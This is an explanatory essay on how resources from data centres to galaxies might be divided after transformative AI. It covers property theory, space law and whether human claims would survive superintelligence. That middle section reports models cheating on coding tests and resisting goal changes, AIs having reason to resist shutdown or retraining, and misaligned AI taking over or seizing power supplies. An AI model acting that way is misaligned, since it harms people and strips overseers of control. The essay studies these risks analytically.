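# Individual and collective control of very large resources after transformative AI

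## What would be divided, and what control of it means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Researchers who expect one or both have begun to ask who would control the resources that such AI could make available, from data centres on Earth to the Sun's light and the stars of distant galaxies. Their proposals differ mainly in how they divide that control between individual owners and groups that decide together.

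"AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China holding superintelligence back until 2040, after which it helps humanity settle space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions auctions that determine who gets how many galaxies, and readers of the scenario's epilogue describe tickets to space that people may keep or sell. If one ticket holder ended up with a galaxy and planned to settle it with followers of a strict religion, what say would everyone else keep?

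Commenters disputed almost exactly this under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the scenario on the Alignment Forum. One reply pointed to the scenario's rules against slavery and torture, and suggested that settlers might also have a right to leave. UmamiCuboid, the pseudonymous reader who had raised the objection, thought such rules were nowhere near sufficient, and considered it a serious loss if the galaxy could have been put to better use. Others defended a policy of live and let live, or wanted to decide the matter by what people would want after much longer thought. They disagree about what a ticket entitles its holder to, which depends first on what there is to distribute.

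### The resources

The nearest resource is AI capital: the chips, data centres and power stations that run AI, and the robots and factories that AI may come to operate. It is tiny compared with the resources discussed below. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's entire power use at about 12 trillion watts, and AI accounts for only part of that. AI capital matters because growth would start from it, and because some people expect to exchange it for the larger resources. *On owning galaxies* describes and rejects the view that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies.

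Ord's estimates for the larger scales, in round numbers, are these:

| Source of power | Watts |
|---|---|
| All human activity today | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The planets and asteroids add little energy, but they hold the material for building solar collectors. Nobody owns most of this now. *How to make the future better* gives that as a reason to work on space governance early, since whoever takes the solar system's resources first might gain a lasting superiority over everyone else.

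The reachable universe extends beyond the solar system to all the galaxies that probes sent from Earth could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never arrive at a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that some 17.5 billion galaxies lie inside that limit and rounds the figure to 20 billion, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe now. Probes with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

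Galaxies are also a poor unit for measuring shares, because two people with one galaxy each could hold very unequal resources. On Ord's figures, the 20 billion galaxies together give off a billion times as much light as the Milky Way, so the average one is about a twentieth as bright as ours, and individual galaxies vary enormously around that average.

### How AI could bring them within reach

A new factory today needs workers, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If AI and robots did all the work, the remaining constraint would be how fast existing factories and machines could produce more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from the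 others (steel needs ore, coal and electricity; machinery needs steel). Once labour is free, those purchases and the equipment each industry needs determine how fast the whole economy can grow. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Binder says that the annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation and that scarce raw materials are no hard barrier, though thermodynamics does limit the speed.

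Going from 12 trillion watts to the full output of the Sun would take about 45 doublings. After the first 14, the total would match all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes one way this might happen. Machines lay a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit around the Sun. There it becomes a Dyson swarm of thin mirrors and collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. The calculation assumes that a third of the captured light does useful work, that a tenth of the available power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Under these assumptions, the machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and remove most of its mass in the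 last four.

The swarm then launches probes. Each carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself, and much else, from the rock and sunlight it finds on arrival. Farther galaxies mainly take longer to reach, so the probes can fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. In the Armstrong and Sandberg case that uses the most energy, two probes set off for each of 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of light speed, and the launch uses as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours. At 99 per cent of light speed, the probes can reach about 4 billion galaxies. This is fewer than Ord's 20 billion because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and because their probes coast and lose speed to the expansion of space.

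The six-hour figure assumes a 30-gram replicator, which nobody yet knows how to build. With a 500-ton replicator, the size of a 1980 design, the same launch would need 11,400 years of sunlight. That is a long time for a government to last, but short compared with the flight itself. There is also an older dispute about whether expansion would go so smoothly. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reviews the claim that self-replicating probes could fill the Milky Way in far less time than its present age, and the objection that simple models omit factors that would slow the expansion. The paper distinguishes a living species that gradually settles hospitable worlds from machines that spread regardless of local conditions. Social and ecological obstacles that slow the species need not slow the machines.

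### Why usable energy stays scarce

Usable energy is finite, so shares could still be disputed even with a couple of galaxies for every living person. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can reach, and every process that does work uses up some of the energy still able to do more. Physicists call this free energy, and writers on this subject often call it negentropy. Better techniques could make the supply go much further. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, by Ord's figures, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. However, 98 per cent of all matter is dark matter or thin intergalactic gas, which may never be usable.

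*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the negentropy of one. Negentropy can be used for computation, which gives a mind that runs on computers more years of life. Those extra years may stay valuable to an owner, whereas extra floor space in a mansion soon stops being worth much.

How scarce the galaxies seem therefore depends on what their holders want. Someone who wants only comfort would be satisfied long before using all their stars, but someone with linear preferences, who always values twice the resources twice as much, would keep wanting more. A few ambitious holders with linear preferences would be enough to give every galaxy a price.

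Ord's limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it thinned out fast enough, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. Ord suspects that the gain would still be finite, because most matter would have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilisations would claim part of the rest. If there were a way to extract power from dark energy itself, that would be a stronger challenge to the limits, because the supply would grow as space expanded.

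### The separate rights within ownership

Exclusive ownership means that one holder may use a resource, keep others out, take its income and transfer it. Joint governance means that a group controls the resource under a shared decision rule. The two can be combined, because ownership can be divided. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle of rights, and different people often hold different rights in the same resource. For example, a tenant lives in a flat, the landlord collects the rent, and the city decides whether anyone may add a floor.

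The same can happen to a galaxy. Call the ticket holder Mara, and suppose that the rights fall out as follows:

| Right | What it allows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Living there, building, running computers on the starlight | A settlement of digital people |
| Exclusion | Turning away other settlers and their probes | A league of neighbouring galaxies |
| Income | Receiving what the galaxy produces | A fund for the population of Earth |
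| Transfer | Selling the title or giving it away | Mara |
| Decision | Settling what the galaxy is for | An assembly that the settlers elect |

Mara has the title and can sell it, but a buyer would get very little. If she recovers the use and the income, she starts to resemble a landowner under strict planning law. If she also takes over the assembly's powers and the guarding of the border, she is close to a monarch. An owner can also lose rights. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes to leave people their galaxies and remove only the right of transfer. Each holding would become an inalienable share, which its holder could not sell, pledge or lease away. Such a holder is still an individual owner in most respects. "Individual" and "collective" are therefore the ends of a range, and a scheme can be near one end for income and near the other for decisions.

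Distance affects what some of these rights are worth. The fund in the example would probably take its income as computing done on the spot, for purposes that people on Earth had chosen, rather than wait for cargo from millions of light years away. Distance limits joint decisions more strictly, because Ord calculates that probes travelling at light speed could get a message back to Earth from only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies they could reach. People on Earth could send instructions to the rest but would never learn whether anyone had followed them. A single assembly with members from everywhere could therefore meet only before the probes leave.

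### Two pure cases

At one end of the range, each holder has all five rights and answers to nobody. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls such a future "galactic anarchy". The best short argument for it is that people disagree deeply about what is worth doing, and if each can act on their own view in their own territory, nobody has to win an argument or a war over it. Defenders of this arrangement on the Alignment Forum appealed to the history of religious conflict, in which living and letting live has worked better than most alternatives. The peace could last if space has defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it.

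Even strong borders do not stop all externalities, which are costs or benefits of someone's action that fall on people who did not agree to it. Forethought fears that some could be very large. The most extreme example is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. If physics permits anyone to trigger it, reckless people in one star system could destroy every other. The case for full sovereignty is therefore much stronger for choices whose effects stay within the owner's holding, and even then the people living there may need protection from the owner.

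The other extreme is a single common plan, in which one decision rule determines what happens at every star and no individual owns a galaxy. The plan might come from a world vote or from a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that makes all the important decisions itself. UmamiCuboid regards roughly this kind of handover, to an obviously aligned system, as the best outcome. If some uses of a galaxy are vastly better than others, leaving each galaxy to its owner's tastes gives up much of its potential value. A common plan could put the best use everywhere, and it would automatically take externalities into account.

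The outcome then depends on how good the plan is, because a mistake affects every galaxy and no independent group remains to do better. Some commenters would have the AI follow coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Others replied that a self who had thought for a thousand years might be so alien that its wishes had no authority over the person alive now. Private holdings carry a related danger on a smaller scale. The researcher Wei Dai expects believers to ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, which could lead to lock-in, where a rule or distribution becomes practically impossible to change.

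Hardly anyone in this debate defends either extreme without reservation. UmamiCuboid concedes that a complete handover is politically harder, and that people alive today might accept it only if they are promised part of the universe. Forethought rejects full self-government but would let settlers do anything that does not threaten grave, galaxy-scale harm, with a guardian AI aboard each probe to enforce that limit.

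### The choices a scheme must make

Any arrangement between the extremes has to settle seven matters, and it can favour individuals on one and the group on the next.

1. Title: whether an unowned galaxy goes to whoever arrives first or starts out as common property.
2. Shares: who receives how much, and whether existing wealth counts.
3. Transfer: whether holders may sell, and how soon.
4. Limits on use: which acts are off limits even to an undisputed owner.
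5. Pooling: what part of the resources or their income goes to purposes that many people share.
6. Joint decisions: which questions a group decides, who belongs to it, and by what rule.
7. Enforcement: who makes a distant holder comply.

Many of these questions need answers before the first launch. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that one early burst of probes might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, on terms that would be difficult to reverse. Waiting to get the terms right loses little by comparison, because each year of delay puts about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, permanently out of reach.

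## Whether human property claims would survive superintelligence

A title to a galaxy is useful only if someone with enough power enforces it. When a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court, and officers will carry out the judgment. Every scheme for dividing space needs similar enforcement, and superintelligence might leave people without it. Simon Lermen made this objection in January 2026 in *On owning galaxies*, which rejects the idea of exchanging OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies.

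### Lermen's argument

Lermen assumes that property rests on force. Owners keep what they have because they, their state or another organisation can stop others from taking it. The Aztecs had great wealth but weaker weapons, so the Spanish took their gold. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any government, so it could override whatever protects owners now.

A superintelligent system would use its power according to its goals. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could keep the universe for its own purposes or hand it to people who might later replace the system. Lermen sees no reason why it would hand anything over because of ownership records in a government database. A benevolent system would also disappoint shareholders, because if it cared about humanity as a whole, it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed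 when it arrived.

If the premise about misaligned AI is right, no human claim would survive. The premise about benevolent AI puts only existing claims in doubt, because the same system might well give each living person a new share. Some of Lermen's commenters made this point, and thought it reasonable to picture each person having a galaxy in a future that had gone well, whatever happened to OpenAI stock.

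Even an AI that obeyed property law might end up owning everything. Lermen expects that it could find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away, since they would be hopelessly outmatched as negotiators.

### Could existing institutions carry over?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments. He agrees that people get nothing if AI is misaligned, but he disagrees with Lermen about what successful alignment would look like, because AI companies are not trying to build systems that pursue the good in general. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a published document that describes how they should behave. Alexander guesses that later versions will still contain instructions like those an employer gives a good remote worker, such as serving the users, obeying national law, and deferring to a corporate board on certain matters. He thinks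 AI will go from remote worker to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to replace this approach. Superintelligent systems would then obey the law because their specification requires it, and money could keep its value.

Much then depends on who controls the specification. Several commenters thought a chief executive could fill the key posts with loyal staff and rewrite it. Alexander answered that the executive would have to do this in public or else secretly retrain every important model, which would take months and need the help of people who might talk. He added that OpenAI's last few alignment teams had quit, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors. One commenter suggested that the executive could avoid the delay by keeping the power to sign and upload a new version and using it at the last moment. Another asked whether a whole company might align AI to its own interests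 at everyone else's expense. The obstacles Alexander described are weaker in that case, because colleagues who stand to gain have less reason to object.

Control could also pass to a few officials and company leaders. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario to which Alexander contributed, an Oversight Committee gains control. A reader saw this committee as a new ruling class that would make shareholders irrelevant. Alexander replied that anyone seizing control would need help from part of the existing elite, who would have their usual reasons for keeping money in use. That is plausible, but owners would then keep their wealth only because the committee allowed it. One commenter thought it more than 90 per cent likely that AI would ignore property, but could still imagine a company board dividing space among its shareholders out of a sense of legal duty. Another thought that people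 who had seized such power would be more likely to split the proceeds equally among themselves.

A superintelligence also might not follow its specification at all. Lermen objects that the current specification is for chatbots and has little to offer a system capable of a takeover. Training a model to comply with familiar requests may not motivate it to comply once it can escape. Commenters in early 2026 pointed out that models were already cheating on programming tasks. A defender replied that training had rewarded the cheating, so the models had learned an exception to a specification they otherwise followed, and that different training prompts reduced the cheating considerably. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also cites tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

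This evidence counts against the assumption that writing "obey the law" into a document is enough. We can infer much less from it about property, because a model that games a coding test breaks an instruction while people still control its hardware, and nobody has observed what a system does when no court or army could stop it. Such a system might behave worse than today's models, if supervision is all that restrains them, or better, if companies correct the training that rewards cheating.

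### A bargain between humans and AIs

Alexander's defence works only if AI follows instructions. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask instead whether AIs with goals of their own could have reasons to leave people and their property alone. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have.

The argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its maker's property. An AI whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its owner's is worth less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps 80 per cent, so the owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib says that anything short of perfect alignment is enough to create this conflict. The AI does not have to want the opposite of what people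 want.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side can either try to permanently disable the other or hold back. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the two sides do | Without contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
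| Only the humans attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | above 5,000 each, after enough trades |

Without contracts, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got if neither had attacked.

A simple right not to be shut down does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose it makes obedience worth 1,500 to the AIs and leaves 3,500 for the humans, who still exploit them. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war that would bring them 1,000. But if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans must keep more than 3,000, which together exceed 3,999. If the humans kept less, they would do better not to exploit the AIs, and the AIs would then be free to attack.

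A peace treaty between the two sides would not work either, because whoever broke it would destroy the courts that could punish the breach. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking.

Granting AIs rights does not guarantee peace. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so war and trade are both stable outcomes. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to trade.

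### When one side is far stronger

The model covers AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would risk a great deal by trying. For AIs that could win while losing almost nothing, Salib and Goldstein concede that granting or withholding rights changes nothing: "We are dead either way." They think even a superintelligence might fall short of that level. In the model, the incentive to trade weakens as AIs approach that level.

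One weakness is that Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but that does not hold if the gains are constant. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and peace never becomes worth more than attack. For peace to be worth more, the discount has to stay below 0.06 per cent per trade. That may be realistic while trade is frequent and valuable, and gains that grew over time would help. But if people have so little to offer that an AI earns a hundredth as much from each trade, the limit falls to 0.0006 per cent.

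Cooperation also depends on trade having no foreseeable end. If an AI knew when people would have nothing left to sell, it would do best to attack then. People who foresaw this would want to attack earlier, the AI would want to attack before that, and so on back to the present.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could stay useful to AIs that outperform them at every task. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy would not, since people need energy too and get less done with it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. They suggest that fusion reactors could relieve an energy shortage on Earth, but the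 exception would still matter a great deal in space, where usable energy would stay scarce.

People might also keep something because war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys a fifth of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain by keeping the peace and sharing the fifth that war would destroy. If the AIs instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and would accept a peace that left people with 2 per cent at most. Two per cent of 20 billion galaxies is still 400 million, or one for every twenty people alive today. That share would fall to zero if the AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing.

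Property rights might even speed up the loss of a balance of power between humans and AIs, because AIs could use their earnings to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also consider a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AIs would still lose a lot by attempting conquest. Both measures work only if people can still detect violations and respond to them.

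Contract rights also don't protect people from Lermen's superior negotiator. Salib and Goldstein note that most US states refuse to enforce children's contracts, because children would agree to bad bargains. They use this to argue that AIs should receive rights only once they can use them well. Adults bargaining with a superintelligence would be in the child's position, and might need similar protection. An inalienable share would protect them, as long as the enforcer refused to recognise its sale.

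### Shared rules without human labour

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason for AIs to respect human property that does not depend on their buying human labour. Alaska has about a trillion dollars of wealth that the federal government does not own, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they do not is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and the economy would suffer badly. AIs that held property under the same rules as people would similarly worry that if human property were seized, theirs might be next.

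The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009), which compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their savings. They are safest where the law that protects those savings is the same law the locals use with each other.

Lermen expects AIs to write their own rules and leave people out of them. Assadi thinks this is less likely if many different AIs join the human economy gradually, because there would be no obvious line at which to stop respecting property claims. Amazon is far better organised than an ice cream seller on a beach, yet both keep their property under the same legal system. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI rapidly overtakes everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property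 rules. The hardest historical case in the essay is Tasmania, where British settlers shared no institutions with the inhabitants and destroyed their society.

Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, but admits that the data are very noisy. The case for gradual change also relies on the weaknesses of models at the time, such as trouble with booking flights, which are a poor guide to superintelligence. Assadi argues that the United States hurt itself when it broke its treaties with the Cherokee, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. That history is not entirely reassuring, since the Cherokee still lost their land.

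### One enforcer for titles and votes

The choice between individual and collective control matters only if AI upholds at least some human-made rules, whether because of its specification, a bargain with people or a legal system it shares with them. If it upholds none, people have nothing to divide. If it decides everything by its own view of what is good, people may receive shares but will not choose the terms.

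In that case joint control is no safer than private ownership, so Lermen's argument is no reason to prefer common ownership. A system that can ignore Mara's title to her galaxy can also ignore the assembly her settlers elect, or a world vote on how to use all the galaxies. Spreading title among billions of people would not protect them either, if a single system enforced all the titles and then stopped. Several independent enforcers might restrain one another, but people would still depend on at least some of them to include human claims in the rules.

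The enforcer therefore has to be given its instructions before any scheme of division can work, and those instructions have to cover more than respect for existing owners. No government has a record of who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached, so even a perfectly law-abiding superintelligence would need a rule for deciding the galaxy's first owner.

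## How unowned resources become owned: first possession or common title

A house buyer gets title from the seller, who got it from an earlier owner, and on Earth this chain often begins with someone who took the land by force. Nobody has ever owned a distant galaxy, so claiming one would wrong no earlier owner. But the first claimant would have no seller to get title from and would need another justification for excluding everyone else. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* illustrates what others lose with the example of a piece of land, where they may no longer roam or pick blackberries once it has an owner.

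First possession gives the land to whoever gets there first. The rule is easy to apply because it requires only a record of who arrived when. Under the best-known philosophical accounts of original title, a claimant must do more than arrive first.

### Labour and what it leaves for others

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from a world that God gave to everyone in common. People own their bodies and therefore their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes something of their own with it and comes to own the result. Locke requires the taker to leave "enough, and as good" for others and to take no more than they can use before it spoils.

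Suppose that a probe belonging to Mara, the ticket holder in the earlier example, lands on an asteroid in an empty galaxy and starts to copy itself. Locke counted the turf his servant had cut as his own, so the probe's digging could count as Mara's labour, or as the probe's own if AIs come to hold property, as Salib and Goldstein propose. But so far the probe has worked on only one asteroid. Even at nearly the speed of light, its copies would need tens of thousands of years to reach all the stars in a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way, and in the meantime nobody would have mixed any labour with most of it. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when he asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and Locke's theory most naturally supports owning just the patch.

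The requirement to leave enough and as good causes more trouble, because the number of reachable galaxies is finite. Whoever takes the last one leaves nothing for the next person and so breaks the rule. The person who took the second-last one therefore broke it too, by leaving only a galaxy that nobody could rightfully take. The same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, including the first. Nozick, who described this regress, preferred a weaker proviso, under which a claim may stand if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed free for all to use. Losing the chance to claim it does not count as a loss, and the owner may compensate people who do lose.

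Mara might keep her whole galaxy under Nozick's proviso if landing a probe counts as taking it, because people who could never have travelled there lose nothing by her claim. The proviso is more demanding for large holdings. In Nozick's example, no one may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and the same restriction applies to an owner whose well happens to be the last that has not dried up. Someone who held nearly all the usable energy that other people could reach would be in much the same position as that owner.

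### Equal claims and rent

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they think natural resources belong to everyone equally. In the philosopher Hillel Steiner's version, anyone may take resources, but a person who takes more than an equal share owes the others the value of the excess. Owners keep the value their own work adds. On Earth, it can be hard to separate that from natural value, because a farm's value may come partly from generations of drainage and fencing. Mara's probe has done almost no work, so almost all of the galaxy's value is natural, and she would owe nearly all the value above her equal share.

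A stricter version holds that everyone owns the resources jointly, so any use needs everyone's consent. Eight billion people would be unlikely to agree on any use, and future people could not give their consent.

Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879) offers a compromise that leaves land in private hands but taxes away its rent. Rent is what a site yields beyond what the same effort would yield on the best unclaimed site. If Mara's galaxy yields ten units a year and the best unclaimed galaxy would yield eight, she pays two. As other settlers take the good galaxies, the best one left might yield only one unit, and her payment would rise to nine although she has changed nothing. She would always keep the return on the probe and on whatever her machines build.

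Automation therefore weakens a claim based on labour and increases what an owner would owe under the two egalitarian accounts. Nozick's proviso is the most favourable to Mara, but how far it helps her depends on how much usable energy remains for other people.

### The law in 2026

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation". A state cannot acquire any part of space by declaring sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

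Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, so a few writers have argued that private owners may claim land in space. Most space lawyers disagree, because the treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do there, and a state cannot grant a title it cannot hold itself. *How to make the future better* notes that it is still unsettled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space, and under Article VIII, objects launched into space or built on a celestial body still belong to their owners.

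Some national laws go further. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell space resources that they recover commercially. It covers non-living resources, such as water and minerals, and sets no limit on quantity. It also states that the United States does not claim sovereignty over any celestial body. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, Luxembourg, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The institute describes the result as a grey zone, in which nations cannot claim sovereignty but their citizens can claim exclusive rights to extract and profit from resources.

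The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, or Moon Agreement, takes the opposite approach. It opened for signature in 1979 and came into force in 1984. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes its central clause, which makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Parties also promise to set up an international regime to govern extraction when extraction is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly.

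Only 17 states are parties to the Moon Agreement. The Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, does not list the United States, Russia or China, and shows that India signed but never ratified. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Even if every country joined, the agreement would be of little use for distant resources because it applies only within the solar system.

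Far more countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020. NASA (2026) announced the 77th signatory, Uzbekistan, in October 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) lists ten principles, including one on space resources and one on keeping operators out of each other's way. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.

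Under these rules Mara could not register the galaxy as hers. Her probe could still use it, she would own the machines it built there, and if she were American she could own any minerals it dug up. If those machines took apart every planet, no minerals would be left for anyone else, even though Mara had never claimed any territory. The legislators who made the mineral rule in 2015 were thinking of mining companies, and nobody has decided whether it should apply on this scale. The ban on appropriation is not permanent either, because a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

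### Common heritage on the seabed

The closest thing to a working common title covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and no state or company can own any part of this seabed. A company with a sponsoring state can apply to the International Seabed Authority for exclusive rights to a site, and would own the minerals it lawfully brought up. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably.

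In the convention's basic scheme, an applicant offers an area large enough for two mines and divides it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, and the applicant gets the other. Because the applicant does not know which half it will keep, it gains nothing by dividing the area unfairly. The same method could work for a group of galaxies that only the claimant had surveyed.

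The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but by July 2025 its members had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining, and no company had started. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law, and a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit in the Pacific. Common title has governed exploration for three decades, but no profitable mine has yet operated under it, and a capable outsider was ready to bypass it once mining began to look worthwhile. Members could respond to an outsider's first seabed mine before there was a second, whereas a single launch of probes could claim most of the galaxies.

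### MacAskill and Moorhouse on concentration

In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects that whichever country or company grabs space resources first may well keep them indefinitely. He calls this "seizers keepers" and thinks it could squander almost all the potential value of the future. He and Fin Moorhouse give the fuller argument in *Better Futures*, Forethought's 2025 essay series. If star systems are easy to defend, or if early arrival brings some other lasting advantage, whoever sends the first wave of the fastest probes could permanently control nearly everything. Ownership might then lie in "a tiny number of hands", those most willing and able to grab resources, and fewer moral outlooks would shape what happens.

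How few groups could compete depends partly on engineering. If Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch proved possible, a group that controlled a hundredth of the Sun's output could complete the same launch in 25 days, and dozens of groups might compete. With the 500-ton replicators, the same group would need more than a million years, so whoever controlled the Sun's whole output would have a very long head start.

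MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several alternatives without settling on one. Countries could ban the ownership or use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval for each claim. They could also agree on rules that take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there, with a possible exception for verified scientific missions. Few people would object today, since hardly anyone expects to make such a trip.

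These measures would delay or restrict claims, but someone would still have to decide what replaces first possession. One option is to give everyone alive an equal share. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that, with little opportunity to trade, many shares would go to people who have no use for them, waste them or do harm with them. Another option is to govern some resources collectively, and a third is to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve. Some environmentalists and people focused on preventing suffering might think the reserve is the only good outcome, while people who value flourishing lives over barren rock would consider it an enormous loss. Forethought's essay concludes that any given allocation is likely to be a catastrophe according to some moral views. That is a reason to doubt every scheme, including first possession, but it doesn't show that first possession is the worst.

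### The case for medium-sized private holdings

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property rights tend to work best, even when people acquire them by being the first to seize a resource. They argue that collective control wastes resources, fragmented control blocks their use, and trade corrects a bad starting distribution. They conclude that fear of concentration should not push people towards common ownership or equal division.

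Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets the full benefit of it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. A private owner would bear all the damage, and so would stop sooner.

Hardin's pasture has no rules, though, and joint governance is a way to make them. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases in which users managed shared resources successfully for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the alpine meadow as they could feed through the winter. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote that user communities can sometimes govern themselves. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, easy monitoring and penalties that grew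 with repeated offences. Members of an assembly spread over millions of light years could not monitor one another in time to react. Ostrom's evidence is therefore more encouraging for the solar system, which light crosses in hours, than for joint management of many galaxies.

Their second argument draws on Michael Heller's 1998 article on the "anticommons". Heller asked why shops in Moscow stood empty in the early 1990s while traders crowded into kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations held separate rights in each shop, such as the right to lease it or to receive the rent, and any of them could block a deal. Mara's galaxy has the same problem when one group controls settlement, another the border and a third the income. A project that needed all three to agree could fail because one held out for a better price.

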